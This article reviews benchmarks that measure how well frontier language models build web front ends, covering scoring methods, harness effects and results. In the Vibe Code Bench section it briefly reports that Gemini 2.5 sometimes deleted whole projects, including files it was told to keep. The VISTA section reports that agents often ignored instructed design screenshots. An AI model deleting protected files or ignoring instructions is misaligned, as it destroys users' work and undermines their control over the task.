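# Measuring how well frontier language models build web front ends, and how that ability has changed across releases

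## Front-end coding and what a test of it has to capture

The front end of a web application is the part that runs in the browser and that people see and use, including the text, forms and buttons, and what happens when someone presses a button. Human programmers used to write all of it, but large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or code on request, now write much of it. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. Researchers and companies measure how well they build front ends by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, or by letting the public vote. The meaning of a score depends on which of a page's qualities the test covered and on exactly what produced the page.

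### How a browser turns files into an application

A web page reaches the browser as text in three languages. HTML structures the content, marking pieces of it as headings, tables or buttons. CSS sets the appearance, such as fonts, colours and columns. JavaScript, a programming language, supplies the behaviour. web.dev's *How browsers work* describes how the browser's rendering engine reads the HTML and CSS and displays the result, while a separate interpreter runs the JavaScript. The JavaScript can keep changing the page after it has loaded.

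*What is JavaScript?*, a beginners' lesson on the web developer reference site MDN, shows the division with a single button. One line of HTML creates the button with a player's name on it, and some CSS gives it a colour, a border and round corners. A few lines of JavaScript ask for a new name when the user clicks, and write that name on the button. If the JavaScript line that attaches the click behaviour comes before the one that finds the button, the browser reports an error and the button does nothing, though it still looks right.

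In an invented example, a bill-splitting app lets its user add friends, enter expenses and see who owes whom. If Ana pays 90 euros for dinner with Ben and Chloe, and Ben then pays 30 for the taxi, each person's share of the 120 euros is 40, so Ben owes Ana 10 and Chloe owes her 40. HTML supplies the expense form and the list of debts, CSS lays them out, and JavaScript calculates the debts and updates the list whenever an expense changes.

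In plain JavaScript, the programmer has to write code that updates every spot where a total appears. With a framework such as React, the programmer divides the page into components and describes how each one should look for given data, and React updates the right parts when the data changes. But React code usually contains notation that browsers cannot run, so a build tool has to translate it first, and the project has to install the libraries it depends on. If either step fails, no page appears. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same tasks in React, in the rival framework Vue and in plain files. All four did best with plain files when they wrote new pages or extended existing ones, probably because less can go wrong with plain files.

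The front end does not include the server. The browser can store Ana's expenses so that they survive a reload, but they then exist only on her laptop. For Ben to see them on his phone, the app needs a back end: a server with a database, a log-in to keep strangers out, and perhaps a connection to a payment service so that he can settle up. Arena, which ranks AI models by public votes, extended its web-building test to such features in July 2026 and ranks the results on a separate leaderboard. Front-end tests usually leave these features out. *WebCoderBench* (2026), for instance, tells the model not to connect to a database and to imitate any server function with mock data. A high score on such a test is no evidence that the app would keep Ana's data safe on a real server.

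### Seven qualities of a finished page

Lei and colleagues hold that success in web coding depends on function, visual fidelity, interaction, responsiveness, accessibility and the user's overall experience. It also matters whether the app starts at all and whether anyone can work on its code later. For the bill-splitting app, that gives seven things to check:

1. It builds and runs. Opening its address brings up the app and not a blank screen.
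2. Its functions work. After the dinner and the taxi, the app shows that Ana should get back 50 euros. A reload does not wipe the expenses, the form refuses a negative amount, and when three people share 100 euros no cent goes missing.
3. It matches the requested design. If the request came with a drawing that puts the debts above the form, that is where they are. Where the request gave no design, the question becomes whether the page looks good, which is partly taste.
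4. It responds well to interaction. Pressing Enter adds the expense, and an error message appears next to the field that caused it. An app can get every debt right and still be a nuisance to use.
5. It fits different screens. On a phone the table of debts narrows or stacks instead of running off the edge. (Web developers call this "responsive" design, which has nothing to do with quick reactions to a click.)
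6. Disabled people can use it. A blind person's screen reader can announce what each field is for, and someone who cannot hold a mouse can reach every control from the keyboard. A programmer can fake a button out of a plain box and some JavaScript. It looks and clicks like a real one, but the Tab key skips it.
7. Others can maintain its code. A second programmer who wants to add currencies finds the splitting rule in one place, not in four.

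A page can have some of these qualities and lack others. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that passes most of its tasks, including searching, filtering and editing, but loses the user's saved changes after a reload. Across the five models tested, the average task score was 87.69%, but only 51.52% of runs produced an app that passed every core task.

Benchmark designers choose how much each quality counts. Qiao and colleagues sort their 764 tasks under eight capability labels. Rules and simulated mechanisms make up 30.6% of the tasks, keeping data consistent across steps and reloads 15.4%, visual quality 11.9%, and direct response to clicks, drags and keys 5%. None of the labels is for accessibility, screen sizes or maintainable code. *WebCoder* (2026) reports whether a project starts, how closely it resembles the design and how many functional tests it passes.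 Arena asks voters to consider functionality, usability, fidelity to the request and taste. An app might do well on all three benchmarks even if blind people could not use it.

The qualities that matter most also depend on the kind of page. Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests from its users into seven overlapping categories, including marketing sites, data dashboards, browser games and simulations. Much of a marketing site's quality lies in its appearance, whereas a chess game must first get the rules right.

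### Why unit tests of single functions miss most of this

For several years the standard test of a code-writing model was much narrower. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives a function's name and a short description, and the model writes the code. One problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the function on prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers.

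Researchers had mostly scored a model's program by how closely it resembled a reference solution, but two programs can do the same job and share hardly a line. Chen and colleagues instead ran the code against unit tests, which accept any program that gives the right outputs. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

The bill-splitting app contains such a function. It takes a list of expenses and returns each person's balance. For the dinner and the taxi, it should return +50 for Ana, −10 for Ben and −40 for Chloe. A HumanEval-style test would check those three numbers. The function would pass even if a misplaced line stopped the "Add expense" button from working, as in MDN's example, or if the debts appeared in white on a white background or off the edge of a phone screen. The test covers part of one of the seven qualities. Arena made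 a similar complaint when it introduced WebDev Arena, its first web-building contest, saying that problems about isolated functions leave out the interface, the libraries and the structure of a whole application.

More and better unit tests would not fully solve the problem, because a request for a web page rarely has only one right answer. HumanEval's descriptions specify what the function must return for any input, but "Build me an app to split bills with friends" leaves most choices to the model. One model may put everything on a single page, while another may lead the user through three steps. Correct apps can even show different debts. One may keep each debt separate and show that Chloe owes Ana 30 and Ben 10, and that Ben owes Ana 20. Another may combine them and show that Chloe owes Ana 40 and Ben owes Ana 10. Everyone ends up with the same money either way, but a test that searches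 the page for "Chloe owes Ana 40" would fail the first app.

Lei and colleagues found that different models returned very different pages for everyday requests, and that an automatic grader could not easily tell a clever reading of the request from a mistaken one. They therefore had a language model expand each request into a design document that fixes the content, interactions and look. Qiao and colleagues write their criteria before any model starts work, and have human reviewers check that each criterion follows from the specification. Both steps make the scoring fairer, but the scores then measure how well a model follows detailed instructions instead of how well it guesses what a customer left unsaid. Good guessing is a large part of what people want when they ask for an app in one sentence.

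### What produced the page

In one-shot generation, the model writes the whole page in a single reply, without running or checking it. WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, worked this way. It instructed the model to put a working React component in one file and return only code. In 18% of votes, people judged both competing pages bad, often because a library was missing or the code did not compile.

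In agentic generation, the model works in many steps with tools, creating files, running commands and often looking at the result in a browser. Code Arena, the successor to WebDev Arena, gives models such tools; InfoQ (2025) covered its launch in November 2025. Qiao and colleagues allow each model up to five hours and 500 steps per application. A one-shot attempt with the dead "Add expense" button fails, but an agent that opens the page and clicks the button can read the error, move the line and try again. One-shot scores therefore reflect how often a model gets things right without seeing the result, while agentic scores also reflect how well it finds and repairs its own mistakes.

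Agentic generation needs a harness, the software around the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines it as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, and the management of context, which determines what stays in the model's input as the record of its work grows. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on repairs to existing code and not on front ends. Swapping the harness usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one, but the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that pass rates shifted by at most 8 points across harnesses, while the amount of text the models processed differed 40-fold. It argues that evaluators should treat model and harness as one unit.

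In front-end tests by Qiao and colleagues, GLM-5.3 ranked second of five models in the OpenCode harness but last in OpenHands. Repeated runs on the same problem also often gave different results, so part of that drop may be chance.

A test score also depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model spends before and during its answer. Anthropic sets most Claude models to high effort by default but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to medium, and users can raise the level to max. Two models tested on default settings may therefore be running at different effort levels. A score applies to the combination of model, effort level and harness. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at high and at max effort as separate entries, and one entry for GPT-5.6 Sol specifies both the effort level and the harness.

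### Four ways of scoring

Lei and colleagues point out that scripted tests can confirm that a button works but cannot judge a layout, and that screenshot comparisons can assess the layout but not whether the button works. A screenshot also captures only one moment, as *FronTalk* (2026) notes, and a reader of the code can overlook errors that appear only in use. *FronTalk* therefore tests the finished page with a browser agent, an AI system that operates the page by clicking and typing.

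A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output. The judge in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) gives separate marks for how well the visible page does the task, how well the code does it, the page's appearance, and the code's quality. Human voters try two pages and pick the one they prefer. Many benchmarks mix methods, such as *WebCoderBench*, which uses a judge model for 5 of its 24 measures.

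| Method | Applied to the bill-splitting app | Qualities it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference, or scripted tests | Software compares a screenshot with the design, or a fixed program enters the dinner and the taxi and checks the debts | Match with the design (comparison); building and running, functions, and anything else the author wrote a check for, such as missing labels (scripts) | Taste and ease of use; correct apps that differ from what the author expected |
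| Browser agent | An AI system adds the friends and expenses and looks at what happens | Building and running, functions, response to interaction, and some of the design | Maintainable code; screen sizes and accessibility, unless the evaluator asks for them |
| Judge model | A language model grades the code, screenshots or video | Design and looks; maintainable code, if it reads the code | Faults that appear only in use, unless it receives a record of that use |
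| Human votes | People try two versions and choose the better one | Functions, design and response to interaction, merged into one preference | Which quality decided the vote; usually other screens, accessibility and code |

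## Scoring against a reference design or with scripted tests

Comparisons with a reference design and scripted tests both require the evaluator to know the right answer in advance, which makes them easy to repeat on thousands of pages.

### How Design2Code compares two screenshots

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, collected 484 real web pages and asked models to rebuild each one from a screenshot. They first removed everything that depended on other files, including all scripts and the destinations of links, and put a placeholder where each image had been. Their prompt asks for a single file of HTML and CSS and tells the model that it need not write any JavaScript. The scoring then goes as follows:

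1. A browser renders the model's code, and software takes a screenshot.
2. The software finds every block of text on both pages. Text recognition makes mistakes on screenshots, so the software instead recolours each piece of text in the code and tracks which pixels change.
3. An algorithm pairs the blocks of one page with those of the other so that the paired texts are as alike as possible. It ignores pairs with a text similarity below 0.5. The block-match score is the area of all matched blocks divided by the area of all blocks on both pages, so missing text and invented text both lower it.
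4. For each pair, text similarity is twice the number of shared characters divided by the total number of characters in the two texts.
5. Position similarity is 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the two blocks' centres as fractions of the page's width and height.
6. Colour similarity comes from a standard formula for how different two colours look to the human eye. It covers only the colour of the text.
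7. For overall image similarity, the software masks the text and feeds both screenshots to CLIP, a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists.

The text, position and colour scores are averages over all matched pairs.

Suppose the target is a screenshot of the bill-splitting app with five blocks of text. The heading covers 24,000 pixels, two lines of debts cover 12,000 each, and the button label "Add expense" and a footnote cover 6,000 each. A model reproduces the first four blocks in the right sizes and colours but leaves out the footnote. It also labels the button "Add expenses" and places it 4% of the page's height too low. It writes no JavaScript, so nothing happens when Ana clicks.

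| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block match | (54,000 + 54,000) ÷ (54,000 + 54,000 + 6,000) | 0.947 |
| Text | Three perfect pairs and one of 2 × 11 ÷ (11 + 12) = 0.957 | 0.989 |
| Position | Three perfect pairs and one of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0.990 |
| Colour | Four perfect pairs | 1.000 |
| CLIP | Output of the network for two nearly identical pictures | Close to 1 |

Restoring the footnote would raise the score. Making the button work would not change a single number.

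The method does reasonably well as a measure of appearance alone. Si and colleagues showed people pairs of generated pages and asked which was closer to the original. A formula that combined the five scores predicted their choice 79.9% of the time. Block match and position counted most in the formula, while text similarity had a negative weight, probably because people look at the layout and do not read every word.

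Scoring against a reference design penalizes a page for differing from the reference, even when the difference is an improvement. When people compared the reference designs with pages by GPT-4V, a 2023 model, they preferred the model's page in 64% of cases.

### Edits, interactions and single components

Much front-end work involves changing existing pages, so *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests editing and repair as well as rebuilding pages from screenshots. Its 900 samples comprise 430 new pages, 359 edits and 111 repairs. The edits come from the histories of real projects on two app-building services. The repairs concern visible faults such as overlapping text, crowded buttons and content that overflows its box, and doctoral students wrote the reference repairs by hand. The tasks cover plain HTML and CSS as well as the React, Vue and Angular frameworks.

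For edits and repairs, part of the score compares the model's code changes with the reference changes. The location score is the number of places in the code that both the model and the reference change, divided by the number that either changes. If the reference repair changes two places, a model that changes one of them and two other places scores 1/4. On edits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's location score was between 0.56 and 0.77, depending on the framework.

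Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble finding the code that needs changing. But a judge model scored the same edits between 8.0 and 9.2 out of 10, and its verdicts on edits matched people's about 96% of the time. Many of the edits probably did what the user wanted with code that differed from the reference. Comparing against reference code can therefore reject even more correct answers than comparing against a reference picture, since many programs produce the same page.

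*Interaction2Code* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tests behaviour with pairs of screenshots, one taken before a user's action and one after. The model has to write a page that changes from the first state to the second when the user takes that action. For the bill-splitting app, the first screenshot might show an empty list, and the second might show the dinner in the list after a click on "Add expense". The benchmark has 374 interactions on 127 pages.

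The prompt also requires the model to give the element a fixed name in the code, such as `interact1`. Selenium, a program that controls a browser, finds the element by that name, operates it and takes screenshots before and after. Software subtracts one screenshot from the other to find the region that changed, then compares that region with the reference.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's image similarity was 0.71 for whole pages but 0.56 for the changed regions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were almost the same. Xiao and colleagues also had people try the interactions and sort the failures into ten types. Fewer than 10% of the interactions were usable when the element was missing, did nothing or did the wrong thing.

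This method catches the button that does nothing, but it would still accept one that adds a 90-euro dinner whatever Ana types, because the reference contains only one before-and-after pair.

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its score on individual components instead of whole pictures. It uses designs for ten web applications and eight Android apps from the design program Figma. People marked 8,487 components on these designs, recording where each one belongs, what kind of interaction it must support and, for links, where it leads. A coding agent receives the pictures, written requirements and a file that describes the pictures' structure, and must build the whole application, including the back end.

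The evaluation program looks for each component in the running application, using its position, its type and any identifying text, and gives it a localisation score L. It then clicks, types in or toggles the component and gives it a behaviour score B. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the joint score is the average of L × B over all the components that count. An "Add expense" button in nearly the right place (L = 0.95) that does nothing (B = 0) therefore scores 0, whereas it would have scored almost full marks under Design2Code.

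Guo and colleagues ran 14 combinations of model and harness, three times on each task. On the web applications, 13 of the 14 scored lower on behaviour (0.543 on average) than on localisation (0.642). GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness scored highest for placing components, at 0.756, but scored only 0.505 on behaviour and came seventh. Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness had the highest joint score, 0.553. On Android, the best score was GPT-6 Astra's 0.378. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. Some of these failures may come from the back end, so they may not all reflect a model's front-end ability.

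The agents often ignored the designs. In 44.5% of the recorded runs they never opened the screenshots, though their instructions told them to.

Guo and colleagues also asked people to rate how faithful the generated web pages were to the designs. The localisation score correlated at 0.66 with these ratings, and CLIP similarity at 0.04. CLIP similarity had helped to predict people's choices in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, where some of the competing pages came from much weaker models. It may be too coarse to rank pages that all look roughly right.

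### How a scripted test works

A scripted test needs no picture. Its author writes a program that opens the page, finds an element, does something to it and compares the result with the correct one. With Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers, the core of a test for the bill-splitting app could look like this:

```
await page.fill('#description', 'Dinner');
await page.fill('#amount', '90');
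await page.click('#add-expense');
await expect(page.locator('#balance-ana')).toHaveText('+60');
```

The first two lines find two fields by their names in the code and fill them in. The third line clicks the button. The last line finds Ana's balance and checks that it is "+60", since she paid 90 euros and her share is 30. The test fails if the script cannot find an element or if the text is different.

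*WebApp1K* (2024) consists of 1,000 problems of this kind, all for React. People chose 20 applications, and GPT-4o drafted 50 user journeys for each, which people then reviewed. In one journey, a user adds a comment to a post. One test checks what happens when this succeeds and another when it fails, both using simulated server responses. Each problem covers a single short journey, so a model can do well without having to keep the parts of a larger application working together.

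Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built Web-Bench because older coding tests no longer distinguished between models. By 2024, the best score on HumanEval, which tests single Python functions, had reached 99.4%. Web-Bench has 50 projects, each with 20 tasks that build on one another. In a bill-splitting project, an early task might be to build the expense form, a later one to add the list of debts, and a still later one to support several currencies. The model always continues from its own earlier code.

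Engineers with five to ten years of experience designed the projects, and each project takes a senior engineer four to eight hours. The reference solutions average 23 files and about 1,950 lines, and the projects average about 72 Playwright tests. Several projects also involve a server or a database, so the benchmark does not test only front-end work.

A task counts as passed only if the application passes all of that task's tests. Pass@1, the first-attempt score, counts the tasks passed before the first failure. A model that passes the first five of a project's 20 tasks and fails the sixth scores 25%, even if it could have done the remaining 14. For Pass@2, the model sees the error messages and can retry a failed task once, and the run ends if the retry also fails.

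Web-Bench scores are therefore lower than the rate at which models pass individual tasks. If a model passed each task with the same probability p, independently of the others, its expected first-attempt score would be (p + p² + … + p²⁰) ÷ 20, which is only 40% when p = 0.9. The best score at launch, in spring 2025, was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness called Web-Agent. Under the same assumption, that corresponds to passing about 84% of single tasks. (Xu and colleagues reported the best of five tries, which raises the score slightly.) Small gains in reliability also produce large gains in the score. For example, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the expected score from 40% to 61%.

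### Coding agents on Web-Bench

Pei, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the newest Web-Bench results in *WebDesignIter* in July 2026. Their harness, also called WebDesignIter, keeps a map of what each project file does and how the files depend on one another, and updates it after every task. The model uses this map to plan each change, writes its own tests, and then edits only the lines that need changing.

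With Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebDesignIter scored 36.2% on the first attempt, compared with 26.4% for Web-Agent. When Pei and colleagues removed the design knowledge from the map, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 34.9% to 23.5%. Of the errors that remained after two attempts, 29% of Web-Agent's were regressions, in which a new change broke something that had worked before, compared with 4% of WebDesignIter's. Logic mistakes were the largest group of WebDesignIter's remaining errors.

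They then compared their harness with four general coding agents:

| Harness | Model | First attempt | Within two attempts | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDesignIter | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.5% | 53.1% | 0.5 million |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7% | 29.6% | 0.8 million |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.3% | 35.6% | 13.9 million |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.2% | 0.6 million |
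| Codex CLI | GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 16.1 million |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.)

The first four rows use the same model, so the differences between them come from the harness and from chance. The differences are large, with WebDesignIter scoring more than twice as high as SWE-Agent within two attempts. But WebDesignIter's designers built it for this kind of task and ran the comparison themselves.

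The last row is not comparable with the others, because Codex CLI ran on a different model. It is also doubtful as a measure of GPT-5.5, since the much older GPT-4o scored twice as high (17.2%) in the simple Web-Agent harness. The low score is more likely due to a mismatch between the harness and the test procedure than to a lack of ability, especially as one early failure forfeits the rest of a project.

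### Why scripts fail pages that work

Besides requiring one wording of the debts, a script depends on names in the code, the order of steps, and timing. The script for the bill-splitting app looks for a button named `add-expense`. A model that names its button `addBtn` fails, though Ana would notice no difference. It would also fail if it put the form behind a "New expense" button, because the script doesn't click that button first. An animation that delays the new balance by a few seconds could also make it fail.

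*WebCoderBench* counts this dependence on prepared tests or reference code among the main weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. It can be especially harmful in a benchmark like Web-Bench, where one over-strict test in the third task would limit every model that failed it to 2/20, or 10%, for the whole project. Xu and colleagues therefore check each project for ambiguous descriptions and for tests that are too strict or too lax.

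VISTA gives a rough idea of how often such programs are wrong. Guo and colleagues had people judge from before-and-after screenshots whether an interaction had worked, and the program's result matched theirs in 88% of cases. The other 12% include both false passes and false failures. VISTA's program is more flexible than most scripts because it can find a component by its position and type as well as by name.

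The usual remedy is to specify the names in the prompt, as Interaction2Code does with `interact1`. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) goes further and gives the model the tests as its instructions. The model writes each solution as a single-file React application, which makes it easy to connect the output to the tests.

Fixed names let a test find the button, but they don't help when the form is behind an extra click or the balance is worded differently. The prompt can specify those details too, though each addition leaves the model fewer decisions to make. Fixed names also create a new way to fail, because a model that builds a working button but doesn't name it `add-expense` gets no credit for it.

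The names can also reveal part of the answer. A model that sees `balance-ana` in the prompt can infer that the app needs a balance for each person, which a weaker model might not have thought of. Evaluators who want to leave the design open increasingly use browser agents, which can look for a button as a person would.

### Which of these tests still separate the best models

Design2Code's similarity scores are saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In 2024, GPT-4o led the original comparison with 93.0 out of 100 for block match and 90.4 for CLIP. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which all scored between 88.7 and 89.1 for block match and between 80.5 and 81.6 for CLIP. GPT-5 is a far better model than GPT-4o, so its lower scores must come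 from differences in how the two teams ran the test, which means that scores from different runs of Design2Code are not comparable.

The saturation here is mostly due to the metrics, because the pages still differed in quality. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B was less than 3 points behind GPT-5 on block match and less than 4 behind on CLIP. But when Yang and colleagues had a judge model score pages for the same benchmark, GPT-5 got 89.7 and Qwen got 41.9.

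Results on DesignBench depend on the framework. In *MulFCoder*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five models rebuild the benchmark's pages from screenshots. Every plain HTML page compiled, and image similarity was nearly the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.83) and GPT-4o (0.81). In Angular, which has stricter rules about how the parts of a project fit together, only 78% of Gemini's pages and 73% of GPT-4o's compiled. In the original DesignBench study, 69% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Angular pages compiled, compared with 95% of its React pages.

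In the latest results, models still had plenty of room to improve on both VISTA and Web-Bench. The best joint score on VISTA's web applications was 0.553, in a comparison that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. On Web-Bench, the highest scores that Pei and colleagues reported in July 2026 were 36.2% on the first attempt and 53.1% within two attempts. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Grok 4.6, which could score far higher because small gains in reliability raise Web-Bench scores sharply.

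## Testing a running application with a browser agent

A browser agent can follow an instruction such as "add a 90-euro dinner that Ana paid for" by looking at the page to find the right fields and button, without relying on the names in the app's code. The drawback is that an AI system now judges whether the app works, and it makes mistakes of its own.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, chose this method after trying others for Vibe Code Bench, which is named after "vibe coding", the practice of describing an app in ordinary language and leaving all the programming to an AI system. As Krishnan (2025) explains in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, the company's engineers could not write unit tests without knowing an app's structure, and specifying that structure in the request would have made it unlike a real user's. They also tried having a language model write unit tests or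 Playwright scripts for each finished app. They found that a browser agent could cover the app's functions on its own and that its verdicts agreed well with those of human testers.

### How Vibe Code Bench builds and tests an app

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for 16 models. The benchmark consists of 100 specifications, each a short description of an app in non-technical language. Of these, 24 are for personal apps, such as a habit tracker, 45 are for apps that someone starting a business might build, and 31 are for internal company tools, such as one for approving purchases. Half of the specifications form a validation set, and the results below come from the other 50.

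Each specification comes with 6 to 23 workflows. A workflow is a sequence of user actions that tests one function of the app, and it consists of substeps that the tester marks as passed or failed. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and workflows, and two product managers edited them, checking that every tested feature was in the specification or clearly followed from it. There are 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps in total, or about 10.5 substeps per workflow.

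One of the benchmark's real tasks is a bill-splitting app. An invented workflow for such an app could look like this:

1. Open the app and start a new group.
2. Add Ana, Ben and Chloe.
3. Open the form for a new expense.
4. Enter "Dinner", 90 euros, paid by Ana and shared by all three.
5. Save it and check that it appears in the list.
6. Check that Ben and Chloe each owe Ana 30 euros.
7. Enter "Taxi", 30 euros, paid by Ben and shared by all three.
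8. Save it and check that both expenses appear.
9. Check that Chloe owes 40 euros in total.
10. Reload the page and check that nothing has changed.

An app can pass substep 9 whether it shows one debt of 40 euros or separate debts of 30 and 10, because the agent can add them up.

The model builds the app in a container, an isolated environment where it can run any command, edit files, install libraries and use a browser. The harness, a modified version of OpenHands, connects the model to Supabase, which provides a database, log-in and file storage, and to MailHog, which catches the app's emails so they never reach a real inbox. It also provides a test version of the payment service Stripe. Of the 100 apps, 28 need email, payments or both.

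The system prompt requires the model to use React and the build tool Vite for the front end, and Supabase for the back end. Without this rule, the apps differed too much for consistent testing. The model also may not use fake payments, and it must start and test the app before submitting it. The prompt makes beautiful design a top priority, although the benchmark does not score design.

The model has up to five hours per app. Krishnan also considered a step limit, but outsiders cannot count the steps a commercial app-building product takes, though they can time it. Some models were still adding features when their time ran out and scored nothing, so the harness now warns them 30 minutes before the end.

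The evaluation software then starts the app. If the app does not start, all of its workflows fail. Otherwise, the software opens a fresh browser for each workflow, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operates it through a program called Browser Use. The model looks at the page, takes up to 100 actions and grades each substep. Each workflow uses its own accounts and data so that one cannot affect another. If the model stops without returning its grades, for instance because it ran out of time, the workflow fails even if the app worked.

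### From substeps to a score

Under the original rule, a workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the mean over all 50 test apps. An app with six workflows therefore counts as much as one with 23.

Suppose the bill-splitting app has ten workflows of ten substeps each. Seven workflows have no failed substeps, two have one each, and one has three. The two workflows with one failure complete exactly 90% of their substeps and pass, while the one with three failures completes 70% and fails. Nine of the ten workflows pass, so the app scores 90%.

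Tran and colleagues counted workflows because, in a simple count of substeps, easy ones such as opening a page could make up for a broken core function. The 90% threshold is meant to allow for minor errors. Krishnan based it on how often human testers agreed with one another.

The threshold also allows a workflow to pass despite a serious error. If the one failed substep in a passing workflow is the check on Chloe's debt, the app can still score 90% while showing her the wrong amount to pay. A workflow with nine or fewer substeps fails if any substep fails, because even one failure in nine lowers the success rate to 89%. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), every substep has had to succeed since November 2026. Under that rule, the bill-splitting app would score 70%.

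### What the models achieved in March 2026

Tran and colleagues ran each model at the highest reasoning effort it offered. GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6% and GPT-5.2 with 53.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.0%, and GLM-5, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 23.4%. The standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but both are clearly ahead of Gemini. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 76 minutes and $11.91 per app, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21 minutes and $8.69.

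The models' scores differ far more on Vibe Code Bench than on SWE-bench, where they fix reported problems in existing software. MiniMax M2.5 was 2.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench and 42.7 points behind on Vibe Code Bench.

One reason is that when a model builds an app from scratch, a single mistake can break the whole app. Among the five best models, 12.8% of apps scored zero and only 8.8% scored 100%. Among the five worst, 73.2% scored zero, and 14.0% did not start. Better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their apps scored zero. Krishnan saw how such failures happened in earlier runs. Gemini 2.5 sometimes deleted the whole project, including files it had been told to keep, and started again. GPT-5 sometimes ran a command that never finished and spent the rest of its five hours waiting.

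The scores also varied a lot with the kind of app:

| Test apps | Number | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No email or payments | 37 | 71.3% | 63.6% | 34.2% |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0% | 46.3% | 23.2% |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Email and payments | 7 | 29.6% | 41.6% | 13.5% |
| Personal use | 12 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| New businesses | 22 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 29.9% |
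| Company tools | 16 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 18.6% |
| Easy | 23 | 81.9% | 73.2% | 44.3% |
| Medium | 19 | 57.9% | 54.1% | 21.4% |
| Hard | 8 | 13.1% | 20.9% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on apps without outside services but only 30% on apps that needed both email and payments. Outside services add ways for an app to fail. For example, if a user settles a debt through Stripe, the payment can succeed while the app still shows the debt. But only seven of the test apps needed both services, and they may also have been more complicated in other ways, so the services may not account for the whole difference.

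Scores fall from the easy apps to the hard ones partly because Tran and colleagues sorted the apps by how well these same 16 models did on them. The models' ranking is more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex led on the easy apps, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (19.9%) beat it on the hard ones. Most models also had difficulty with company tools, which often give users different roles, so an employee might be able to request a purchase but not approve it. Claude Opus 4.6 did only slightly worse on these tools than on apps for personal use.

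Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows of apps that did start by type of error:

- In 46.7%, the app lacked a feature from the specification.
- In 20.4%, sign-up, log-in or the assignment of roles did not work.
- In 14.8%, the app blocked an action that it should have allowed, usually because of faulty database rules about who may read or change which records.
- In 6.0%, something did not appear on the page, or the agent could not get from one page to another.
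- In 1.9%, the app stored wrong data or the server mishandled an operation.
- The remaining 10.2% had other causes.

Only the display and navigation errors are clearly front-end errors. Log-in problems and blocked actions, which together make up 35%, depend largely on the back end, and a missing feature can be due to either. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model writes bad front ends. A respectable score also doesn't show that the pages look good. When Krishnan inspected apps from 2025, most of those by Qwen and GLM models had no styling, though they scored about as well as some better-looking ones.

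### Self-testing, vision and reasoning effort

Models that used the browser more while building also scored higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser actions per app and score was 0.72, and it did not change when Tran and colleagues controlled for how long the models worked. The number of file edits had almost no correlation with score (0.09).

Self-testing probably improves apps, since a model that finds a dead button by clicking it can repair it, but the correlation does not establish this. A more capable model may both write better code and test more. App quality can also affect how much a model tests, because a model whose app never starts has nothing to click on. With only 16 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.90.

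Tran and colleagues also note that GPT-5.2 made an average of 26.4 browser actions per app and scored 53.5%, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. However, GPT-5.2 ran at "xhigh" effort and GPT-5.2-Codex at "high", so the effort setting may account for part of the difference in scores.

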